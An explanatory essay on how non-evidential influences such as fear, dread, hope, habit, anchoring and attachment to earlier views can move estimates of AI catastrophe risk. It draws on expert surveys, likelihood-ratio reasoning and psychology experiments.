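# Non-evidential influences on AI risk estimates: fear, habit, imitation and incentive

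## What an AI risk estimate is and what can move it besides evidence

An AI risk estimate is a stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause a specified harm, usually by a specified date. Many people in the field call their own estimate p(doom), an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Published figures span the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can keep a superintelligent system under control, gives 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the probability at effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) starts from this contrast.

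AI researchers also disagree widely with one another. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Without the most extreme tenth, the answers still ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%.

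People whose estimates are this far apart may have seen different evidence, or weighed the same evidence differently. Fear, habit, the opinions of friends and the interests of an employer can also raise or lower an estimate. Some of the gap isn't disagreement, because people were answering different questions.

### Harm, date and conditions

A complete risk estimate names the harm, the date by which it would happen and the conditions the forecaster assumes. In conversation, people often leave out at least one of these. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a list of estimates for human extinction after people lose control of a superintelligent system. The list puts the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, above 95%. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. But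 Amodei was speaking of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and he included both failures of the AI itself and its misuse by people, organisations and states. This event is wider than extinction through loss of control, so his probability for the narrower event can only be the same or lower. His estimate and Hinton's are therefore at least as far apart as the quoted figures are.

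The vocabulary makes this harder to notice. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both worried writers and their critics used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

Conditions matter as much as the harm. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies forecasting, asked its standing panel of AI experts about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts answered twice. First they assumed slow progress up to 2030, with AI remaining a capable assistant to human workers, and then rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

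| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose two people accept the figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, that progress must be either slow or rapid. One thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance and the other 75%. Their overall estimates are 4% and 8%. They agree on how dangerous AI would be in each case, so the whole gap comes from their timelines, meaning their forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability.

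The same experts gave a median probability of 62% to a smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave it 70%. A newspaper could accurately quote the panel at either 62% or 1% for the same year, depending on which harm it meant.

An estimate can also change meaning when it is repeated without its definitions and assumptions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. For one kind, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, they gave a mean probability of 21.5% that the harm would reach the catastrophic level within five years. That level meant,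 for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts were told to assume that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions. This leaves out the financial threshold and the assumption about safeguards. As a result, an expert who thought a $100 billion loss fairly likely but a million deaths very unlikely appears to have predicted the deaths.

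### Evidence as a ratio

Once the claim is fixed, an observation is evidence for it if the observation is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of that evidence.

Take someone who gives 5% to the claim that AI poses some specified danger. Picture 1,000 possible worlds that fit everything she knows, with the danger real in 50 of them and absent from 950. Now a laboratory test turns out badly. Suppose such a result would occur in 40% of the dangerous worlds and in 20% of the others, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. That leaves 20 dangerous worlds and 190 safe ones, and 20 out of 210 is about 9.5%. If the bad result were equally probable either way, say 40% in both, it would leave 20 dangerous worlds out of 400, and she would still be at 5%. In general:

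odds after the observation = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The odds of 5 to 95 become 10 to 95, which is again a probability of about 9.5%. The formula does not depend on how vivid or alarming the result is. A dramatic test failure that is equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the estimate unchanged.

A ratio also applies only to a particular claim. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk on extinction from AI. Their data were 3,734 times more probable if listeners tended to raise their estimates of the risk than if rises and falls were equally likely. This is very strong evidence about the audience but hardly any about AI.

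### Causes without a bearing on the claim

A non-evidential influence is a cause that moves an estimate without bearing on whether the claim is true, or that moves it further than its bearing warrants. Most of the interesting cases are of the second kind. If the woman at 5% is frightened by the test result and moves to 30%, she has treated the result as about eight times as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one, though she herself put the ratio at 2. That ratio warrants a rise of about four and a half points, and the other twenty came from something else. Her colleague also started at 5% and accepts the ratio of 2, but he finds the subject tiresome and stays at 5%, which leaves his estimate about four and a half points too low.

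The American philosopher and psychologist William James listed such causes in 1896. Among the factors that settle what people believe, James, in *The Will to Believe*, counted fear, hope, prejudice, passion, imitation, partisanship and "the circumpressure of our caste and set". He added habits of belief that a person once chose and can no longer escape. Most belief, he thought, is "faith in some one else's faith": he and his listeners accepted molecules and democracy on the prestige of those opinions, and were content with a few arguments to recite in case anyone objected. James had an example of professional interest too. A leading biologist had told him that even if telepathy were real, scientists ought to band together to suppress it, since it would upset the uniformity of nature on which their work relied. James suspected that the same man would have found the evidence good enough had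 somebody shown him a use for telepathy in his science. (Whether such causes are ever legitimate is a separate matter, on which James opposed the mathematician W. K. Clifford.)

James's list applies to AI with little change. Fear can raise an estimate, and hope, or a wish not to think about the subject, can lower it. Habit keeps an estimate near where it started. Imitation includes deference, which means adopting or moving towards another person's estimate because that person holds it. Professional interest can pull a company's engineer towards a low estimate and a safety researcher, whose field exists because of the danger, towards a high one. The wording of a survey and the choice of people to ask, which are not on James's list, can also move a reported figure.

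Language models, like people, may repeat risk estimates they have picked up from others. Kauk recently put the 2023 survey question to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. It would be a mistake to treat these as 241 independent estimates. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what humans have published, including polls of experts, and some 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

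### Three places where an influence can act

A person's credence is how strongly they actually believe something, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their stated estimate is the number they give to others. A reported figure, such as a survey median, also depends on who is in the group. An influence can change any one of these without changing the others, and the remedy differs in each case.

In the example above, fright changed the reader's credence. Suppose an engineer privately believes 20% but tells a journalist 5% because her employer is about to sell shares, or tells a room of worried friends 40%. Her credence is still 20%. Anonymous polling would help reveal her actual estimate, but it would not undo the effect of fright on the reader's. Published arguments have the same limitation as published numbers. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), who extracted the reasoning of guests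 on a long-running interview podcast, point out that the reasons people express need not match the private reasoning behind their opinions.

A group's average risk estimate can change when people join or leave, even if every member is honest and keeps the same estimate. Imagine a team of ten in which five people estimate the risk at 2%, three at 10% and two at 30%, for an average of 10%. If the two most worried members resign, the average falls to 5%. If they then join a safety organisation whose average was below 30%, that average rises. Statisticians call this a selection effect, a distortion of a group's figure caused by who joins the group or answers the survey.

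In the Harvard survey, influences may have entered at several of these places. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 on a nearly identical question. Kestin and Soares attribute the gap partly to self-selection, since the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also cite AI's progress between the two surveys and a difference in the Harvard question, which told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They note that listeners may have felt social pressure after the talk to report a higher number, which would affect the stated estimate. They do not treat the researchers' 5% as a neutral baseline either, because people who see little danger in AI may be more likely to choose a career in it.

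### Where the line blurs

Other people's opinions can be evidence about AI risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and Swoboda and colleagues report that he did so because he was worried about the damage AI systems might do. His departure is some evidence of risk, because he knew the technology well and someone who does is more likely to leave in alarm if the danger is real.

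The difficult part is estimating how much more likely an observation is in a dangerous world than in a safe one. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's staff would resign in protest in a dangerous world, and 1% in a safe one. One resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 10. But each colleague who stays is evidence of safety, with a ratio of about 0.91. If twenty people decide independently and one leaves, the combined ratio is about 1.6. Newspapers report the resignation but not the nineteen people who stayed, so a reader who relies on the news will raise their risk estimate too much. These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If worried friends or a better offer would have led 10% of the staff to leave even in the safe world, the resignation provides no evidence either way. If salaries would keep nearly everybody in place whatever they believed, the nineteen who stayed are only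 very weak evidence of safety.

Fear is similarly hard to separate from evidence. A person may be afraid because she has read the test results, and then the fear is part of how the evidence changed her estimate. The fear is a separate influence only to the extent that it changes her estimate in ways the results do not justify, or if she also counts the fear itself as another reason.

Patterns in what people believe also do not show whether evidence produced those beliefs. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety research. This may be because those concepts contain good arguments, so that reading about them supplies evidence. But people who already worry may be more likely to read about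 them, or the concepts and the worry may both spread through a social circle. The clusters may simply reflect consistency, since anyone who expects AI to have no goals of its own will naturally expect to be able to switch it off.

### Why AI risk is especially exposed

In most fields, evidence eventually outweighs a forecaster's starting estimate. If one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, move them to 91% and 99.9%, and the source of their starting estimates hardly matters. A single such observation moves them only to 2% and 67%. When evidence is scarce, the result depends mostly on the starting estimate, which may have come from fear, habit or the opinion of the forecaster's circle.

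Evidence about AI catastrophe is scarce in this sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that there is no historical record of the outcome and no standard method for calculating p(doom), so estimates rest on theoretical argument and personal judgement. Plenty of facts about present systems exist, but most of the disagreement is about other things. Koçak and colleagues compared the arguments of LeCun and Yampolskiy and found that both agreed on the current state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and the answer to neither question can be looked up.

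Scoring the forecasts would not help much. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, we can check within a year how often it rained. A 10% forecast of catastrophe by 2100 may not be settled until then, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to score it. Even reaching 2100 safely would be only weak evidence for the lower of the panel's two medians over the higher, since the probability of that outcome is 98% under the lower and 90% under the higher, a ratio of about 1.09. The obvious substitute is a good record on other questions, but Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its 2022 tournament on existential risk, finds only limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI, long-range questions or events unlike those they trained on.

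We may be able to check forecasts of smaller harms sooner. If an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion occurs by 2050, the Institute's experts give even odds that it will have happened by 2035. A forecaster who does well on that question deserves some trust about accidents and cyberattacks, but might still be badly wrong about extinction.

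## Fear, dread and hope

When there is too little evidence to outweigh a starting estimate, that estimate can come from a feeling. Psychologists have studied how this happens since the 1970s, mostly by asking students and paid online volunteers about topics such as nuclear power, heart attacks and gambles. Their experiments suggest how fear might raise an estimate of AI risk, how hope might lower one, and roughly how large the effects are likely to be.

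### The affect heuristic

Someone asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe will probably find the question too hard to work out. She may instead answer based on whether she feels good or bad about AI, which she can easily tell. Psychologists call this shortcut the affect heuristic. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* explains that consulting a feeling is easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the judgement is complex or mental resources are limited.

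If people judge risk this way, information about a technology's benefits should change their view of its dangers. Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, found that it did. In one experiment, information that changed how much people liked a technology also changed their ratings of both its risks and its benefits. People generally rate riskier things as less beneficial, and another experiment found that this pattern grew stronger under time pressure.

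Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits, and rated both again. The rating that the text had not discussed changed as follows:

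| Subject of the text | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk fell by 0.14 |

Summaries of the replication often cite its correlations between changes in risk and changes in benefit, which were −0.87 and −0.84 in the two samples, against −0.74 in the original. Each correlation is based on only twelve group results, one for each combination of text and technology, and measures how consistently the two ratings moved in opposite directions. The ratings moved by about a point at most, so the correlations make the effect sound much larger than it was.

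If this applies to AI, an engineer excited about new medicines might lower her estimate of catastrophe, although a new medicine has little bearing on whether people can keep control of a more capable system. The last row suggests that the reverse is less of a problem, because people who learn that a technology is less useful than they thought don't conclude that it is more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues also caution that neither they nor Finucane's team showed that feelings caused the effect. Participants may have read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

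### Dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked why some technologies alarm people more than others. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated their study with 83 Americans recruited online. Participants rated the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies, then rated each on nine scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily and can control it, whether scientists understand it, whether it kills many people at once, and whether people dread it "on the level of a gut reaction".

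Two factors, dread and uncertainty, explained most of the pattern, as they had in the original 1978 study, but dread had more influence this time. Dread was associated with risks that are catastrophic, fatal and hard to control, and uncertainty with new and poorly understood ones. Nuclear power received an average risk rating of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year.

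AI was not on the list, but an AI catastrophe would score high on nearly every one of these scales, so it's reasonable to expect people to dread it. It's less clear how dread affects their probability estimates. Participants were rating "risk", and a person can call something risky because it is likely or because it would be terrible. People asked for the probability of extinction are estimating only how likely it is, so someone may dread extinction intensely and still give it 1%. Some of the characteristics that produce dread are also evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. If nobody knows how to control a system, that is a reason to think it more dangerous, and a person who raises her estimate for that reason is mistaken only if she raises it too far.

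In 2001, George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues argued that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered assessment of it, and that when this happens, the emotions often determine what people do. They called this idea "risk as feelings". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described such a gap between his gut feeling about AI and his explicit probability. Fear may therefore affect whether a researcher signs a petition or changes jobs without changing her estimate.

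People who share an estimate can also differ in how cautious they are. Yoshua Bengio gives an example from physics in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). In 1939 Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10% chance and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution. We can infer little from Szilard's precautions about whether he would have given a higher number than Fermi.

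### Fear, anger and hope

According to appraisal theory, each emotion involves a particular way of judging a situation. A frightened person sees events as uncertain and beyond her control, while an angry person feels sure of what has happened and able to do something about it. If so, fear and anger should have opposite effects on estimates of risk. Early researchers on emotion and risk had divided feelings into pleasant and unpleasant ones, and expected all the unpleasant ones to make people pessimistic.

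Lerner and Keltner, in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk, while angry people made optimistic ones. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. The pattern appeared both in people who were often afraid or angry and in people the experimenters had made afraid or angry.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of the four studies with 780 Americans. Participants answered questions about their temperament, then compared their own chances of 23 events, such as having a heart attack or doubling their income, with those of similar people. Fearful people were again more pessimistic, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism.

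Angry people were slightly pessimistic overall, but many were also fearful. Once Lu and colleagues held fear and happiness constant, anger was associated with optimism, but only about good events. Angry people were more pessimistic about bad events, as fearful people were. An AI catastrophe is a bad event, so the familiar claim that anger lowers perceived risk probably doesn't apply to it. Anger at AI companies may well raise a person's estimate of the risk.

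Hope did not fit appraisal theory either. The theory predicted that hope would resemble fear when events were ambiguous, because a hopeful person is uncertain about the outcome, but hope was associated with optimism instead. However, when the other emotions were held constant, hopeful people expected more good events but no fewer bad ones. A hopeful researcher might likewise expect a great deal from AI without thinking a catastrophe any less likely.

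The replication measured lasting temperament and left out the experiment in which Lerner and Keltner induced emotions, so it can't show that fear caused the pessimism. Its participants also compared themselves with other people, a very different task from estimating what will happen to humanity.

### How far fear moves an estimate

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 9,544 people. Fear was correlated with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk, at 0.22 on average. In experiments that induced fear, for example with film clips, music or frightening memories, the average correlation was 0.15. If the frightened and calm groups are the same size, this puts the average frightened participant about 0.3 standard deviations above the average calm one in caution or estimated risk, higher than roughly 62% of the calm group.

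We can translate this very roughly into AI risk estimates. If the answers to the 2023 survey of AI researchers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of odds, their spread implies that one standard deviation is about a tenfold change in the odds. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations would double the odds, and move a researcher from the median of 5% to about 9.5%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 should move her just as far, so the effect isn't trivial. But to get from 5% to Yampolskiy's 99%, the odds would have to rise nearly 1,900-fold.

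The calculation assumes that laboratory fear is a fair guide to the fear that researchers feel. The fear in these experiments was brief and unrelated to the risk participants were judging, whereas a researcher may be afraid of AI itself for years. Wake and colleagues compared studies and found no reliable sign that stronger fear had a larger effect, although the results varied so widely, from −0.52 to 0.84, that an average may describe few real cases.

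Other researchers have failed to find related effects. In experiments with more than 1,900 people, Alempaki and co-authors tried to change attitudes to risk by reminding participants of good or bad experiences. They found no systematic effect, though people who felt better took more risk. Another well-known claim was that people prefer emotionally attractive prizes more strongly when the prizes are uncertain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large repeat of the study found a very small difference in the opposite direction.

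The experiments give no firm reason to think that AI researchers are either more or less susceptible to the influence of feelings than the public. Researchers know more about the technology than most of these participants, and they can think about a question for months. But knowledge helps less when there are no past cases to learn from, and feelings might matter more on such an uncertain question. Lerner and Keltner did find a wider gap between fearful and angry people when events were ambiguous. In the replication, the result depended on how Lu and colleagues sorted the events. With the 2001 classification, fear had a coefficient of −0.36 for ambiguous events and −0.14 for clear ones, where a more negative number means that fearful people were more pessimistic. With the participants' own ratings of ambiguity, the coefficients were −0.17 for ambiguous events and −0.22 for clear ones.

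### Wishful thinking, avoidance and science fiction

Feelings can also keep estimates low. Wishful thinking means judging something more likely because one wants it to be true. Bengio began his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* partly because, he wrote, "I would really like to be convinced that we need not worry." A person with that wish may accept a reassuring argument after one reading but check an alarming one line by line for mistakes.

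Avoidance works differently, because people turn away from distressing information before judging it. Someone who starts with a low estimate and avoids the subject will keep the low estimate, whatever the evidence. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists the avoidance of thoughts about death among the reasons why warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public. It also mentions exponential growth bias, a tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work for campaigning and policy organisations, and they wanted to know what makes people engage. Someone who ignores a warning may think extinction unlikely, or may think it quite likely and be unable to bear the subject.

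Worried people can have similar motives. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov discuss psychological reasons for being an "AI doomer" and for not taking the risks seriously. A person who has rearranged her life around the danger might avoid reassuring evidence because it would be painful to learn that she needn't have done so.

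The resemblance between AI catastrophe and well-known films could raise a person's estimate by making the event easy to picture, or lower it by making the event seem like fiction. When the political scientist Emma Hoes announced a study of AI warnings, she referred to existential risk as "sci-fi doom", a phrase that *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls totally inappropriate. Bengio replies to this sort of dismissal that nuclear power and spaceflight were also science fiction before they became real. Other science fiction inventions, such as time machines, have never been built.

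Screenwriters choose plots that entertain, and they would probably have written about hostile machines whether or not such machines were possible, so the films are almost no evidence either way. A sounder objection to detailed scenarios is that each extra detail makes the exact story less probable, but this doesn't apply to the broader claim that people might lose control of an AI system in some way.

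### Experiments with warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether apocalyptic warnings crowd out other concerns, using three online experiments in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks. DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation, reports that concern about present problems remained high even after dramatic warnings. Participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of existential danger, whereas we would expect extinction to worry them most if dread governed their reactions to AI.

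Trippenbach and colleagues came to a compatible conclusion after testing messages on 1,063 people. They found that concern about AI rises when the message is about harms close to home, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The most dreadful outcome was not the one that concerned people most, perhaps because they regard the closer harms as more likely or as already happening.

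We can't tell from these experiments how much fear contributes to a probability estimate. A person can be more concerned about an event without thinking it more likely. A warning about extinction may also contain a reason to believe it, as the Harvard talk did, so any change in the audience could come from the argument or from the alarm. To isolate fear, an experimenter would have to frighten people without telling them anything about AI, and then ask for their estimates. Hoes and Gilardi studied a different question, and their participants were members of the public.

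### Bengio's account

Researchers have described their own reactions, and Bengio's essay gives dates and reasons for his. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, published in 2019, and understood its argument that AI might not share human intentions, but was not moved by it. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, he felt good about his work, and he was, in his words, "somehow looking the other way".

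After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He had not expected systems to master language so soon, and he had been working for over two years on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning they still lacked. He changed his timeline to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over the winter and spring, and as he read more about AI safety he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He found this hard to absorb because it made him question the value of his career, and he thought about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. On some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

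In this account, the new evidence comes first, then the shorter timeline, and then the distress. For years, a comfortable view of his work had helped him avoid dwelling on an argument he already understood, and he still wanted to look away after he changed his mind. If his memory is right, his feelings held his estimate down for longer than they could have pushed it up.

But an account like this is better evidence of what a person experienced than of what caused his beliefs. Bengio can't observe what he would have concluded if the subject had left him calm, and he thinks cognitive biases are probably still affecting his judgement. The order of events is uncertain too. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, based on an interview, reports a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, followed by months of intellectual and emotional adjustment. In the essay, he was looking for errors at that point. He may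 have had the reaction and looked for errors in the same week, and months later he might not have been able to say which came first.

We should also be careful about drawing conclusions from essays of this kind as a group. Researchers who were never interested, or who were frightened for a month, looked into the arguments and calmed down, have less reason to publish one.

### Which came first

Many researchers who worry about AI risk are probably frightened, and critics sometimes use this to explain their views. But good evidence can frighten people too, so we can't tell from their fear whether it produced their estimates. Similarly, a sceptic may be calm because he has examined the arguments and found them weak, or his wish to stay calm may have led him to that judgment.

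An experiment could test whether fear raises risk estimates or high estimates cause fear, by changing the fear and leaving the evidence alone. A hundred worried researchers would give their estimates anonymously, and half of them, chosen at random, would receive a treatment for anxiety that never mentions AI. Both halves would see the same news about AI over the following months. If the treated half became calmer and their estimates fell relative to the others, fear was helping to keep the estimates up. If they became calmer but their estimates stayed the same, fear was a consequence of the estimates, or at least was no longer supporting them. Some researchers could show both effects, with a high estimate causing fear and the fear raising the estimate further. The size of the fall would then show how much the fear was adding.

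An experimenter could do the equivalent for sceptics by removing the avoidance. The experimenter would offer them a mix of alarming and reassuring results, record which ones they chose to read, and then pay them to read the rest. If they had skipped mostly alarming results, and reading those results raised their estimates by about as much as the evidence warranted, then avoidance had been keeping their estimates low.

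An easier check is to ask people to estimate unrelated dangers whose frequency we know, such as plane crashes or house fires. If a generally fearful temperament explains high estimates of AI risk, the people who give those estimates should overestimate these dangers too. If they are as accurate as their colleagues, temperament is a poor explanation, although a specific fear of AI could still explain their estimates.

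Asking for the estimate again later is another test, because fear often fades. If a researcher is much calmer after a year, has seen no important new evidence and gives the same estimate, then fear is not sustaining it now. Fear may still have produced the original estimate, since people can keep repeating a figure long after the fear has gone.

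## Habit, anchoring and slow revision

A researcher who has given the same probability for years may have checked it against each new result and found no reason to change it, or may just be used to it. Psychologists have described three ways people stay too close to an old number. In anchoring, they start from a figure they happen to have heard and adjust it too little. In conservatism, they give new evidence too little weight. They may also defend a view because they already hold it or have published it. Each of these can preserve a high estimate as easily as a low one.

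### Anchoring

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. The wheel stopped at 10 for one group of participants and at 65 for another. Participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than their number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

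Someone estimating AI risk has usually heard several numbers already, such as the 5% median from surveys of researchers or Hinton's 50%. Unlike the number on the wheel, these may be based on relevant knowledge, so it can be reasonable to move towards them. Anchoring is any movement beyond what that knowledge justifies. An experimenter could measure it by asking researchers whether the risk is above or below a number picked by rolling a die, and then asking for their own estimates. If the researchers who got 40% gave higher estimates than those who got 2%, the difference would be anchoring, because the numbers were random.

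Anchors outside the laboratory are often real figures that have gone out of date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast events in 2025. One question, on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year, gave the current figure as $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from the previous August. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. An up-to-date figure would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains a small part of the error and underestimated growth explains most of it.

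### Conservatism

The psychologist Ward Edwards tested how far people revise their beliefs when they know exactly how strong the evidence is. In an example from his *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), one bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The task is to estimate how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

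Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag, and each blue chip has a ratio of 3/7. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips have a combined ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. Since the odds started even, the probability that the bag is mostly red is about 97%. Most people say something between 70% and 80%. A person who says 75% has moved to odds of only 3 to 1, which is about how far four chips in the same proportion should have moved her.

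Suppose people also give evidence about AI only a third of its proper strength. Someone who starts with a risk estimate of 5% and sees ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, should reach 98% but reaches only 35%. Someone who starts at 90% and sees ten independent observations, each half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, should fall to about 1% but falls only to 47%. Both have changed their minds a great deal and would probably consider themselves open to evidence.

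Some of the shortfall in these experiments may come from how people state their estimates, because they dislike giving numbers as extreme as 97% even when they are nearly certain. Dale Griffin and Tversky, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), found that people underreact to unremarkable evidence from a large sample but overreact to striking evidence from a small one. The same researcher might therefore overreact to one alarming demonstration and underreact to several years of steady improvement.

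### Attachment to an earlier view

A conservative person discounts evidence on both sides, whereas someone attached to a view mainly discounts the evidence against it. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed this one-sided discounting in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They had 48 students, half supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Each group found the study that agreed with its view more convincing, and the students reported holding their original views more strongly afterwards.

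People find it harder to abandon a view once they have published it. A sceptic who has spent ten years telling journalists that the danger is imaginary would be embarrassed to announce a 20% estimate, and a campaigner who has predicted disaster would be embarrassed to announce one of about 2%.

Some forecasters do revise their estimates in public. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published an influential forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. She centred it on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved to 2040, as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own article from March 2025 and found its forecasts too slow. This correction was fairly comfortable, since faster progress supports his earlier argument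 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Lifland and Kokotajlo had more to lose, because they had helped to write a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they reported that AI was advancing on measurable quantities at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. But forecasters who grade themselves in public are probably less attached to their old views than most people.

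Attachment to earlier answers is also unlikely to explain some stable survey results, because the respondents had not given any. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers first contacted in 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, a result not significantly different from that of a 2016 survey.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results for 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more. One level is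 the whole distance between electricity and agriculture, so many of the 74% may have revised considerably, and the figure is not clear evidence of inertia.

### Caution about abstract arguments

Critics of the machine learning field think some of its members keep their risk estimates low out of professional habit. These researchers settle questions by running experiments, so they may give little weight to arguments about systems nobody has built. They may also assume that things will go well by default and wait for overwhelming evidence to the contrary. The critics find the field's calm hard to reconcile with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, in which 48% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

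The critics add that researchers generalize too readily from familiar systems. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, never endangered anybody. Its harmlessness is evidence about a much more capable system only to the extent that the two are alike in the properties that determine whether a system is dangerous.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference between cautious predictions and cautious decisions in 2001 with a toll bridge. An accountant forecasting revenue is being conservative if she assumes half the expected traffic, while an engineer designing the bridge is being conservative if he assumes ten times the expected traffic. The example supports taking precautions against unlikely dangers, but not raising estimates of how likely they are.

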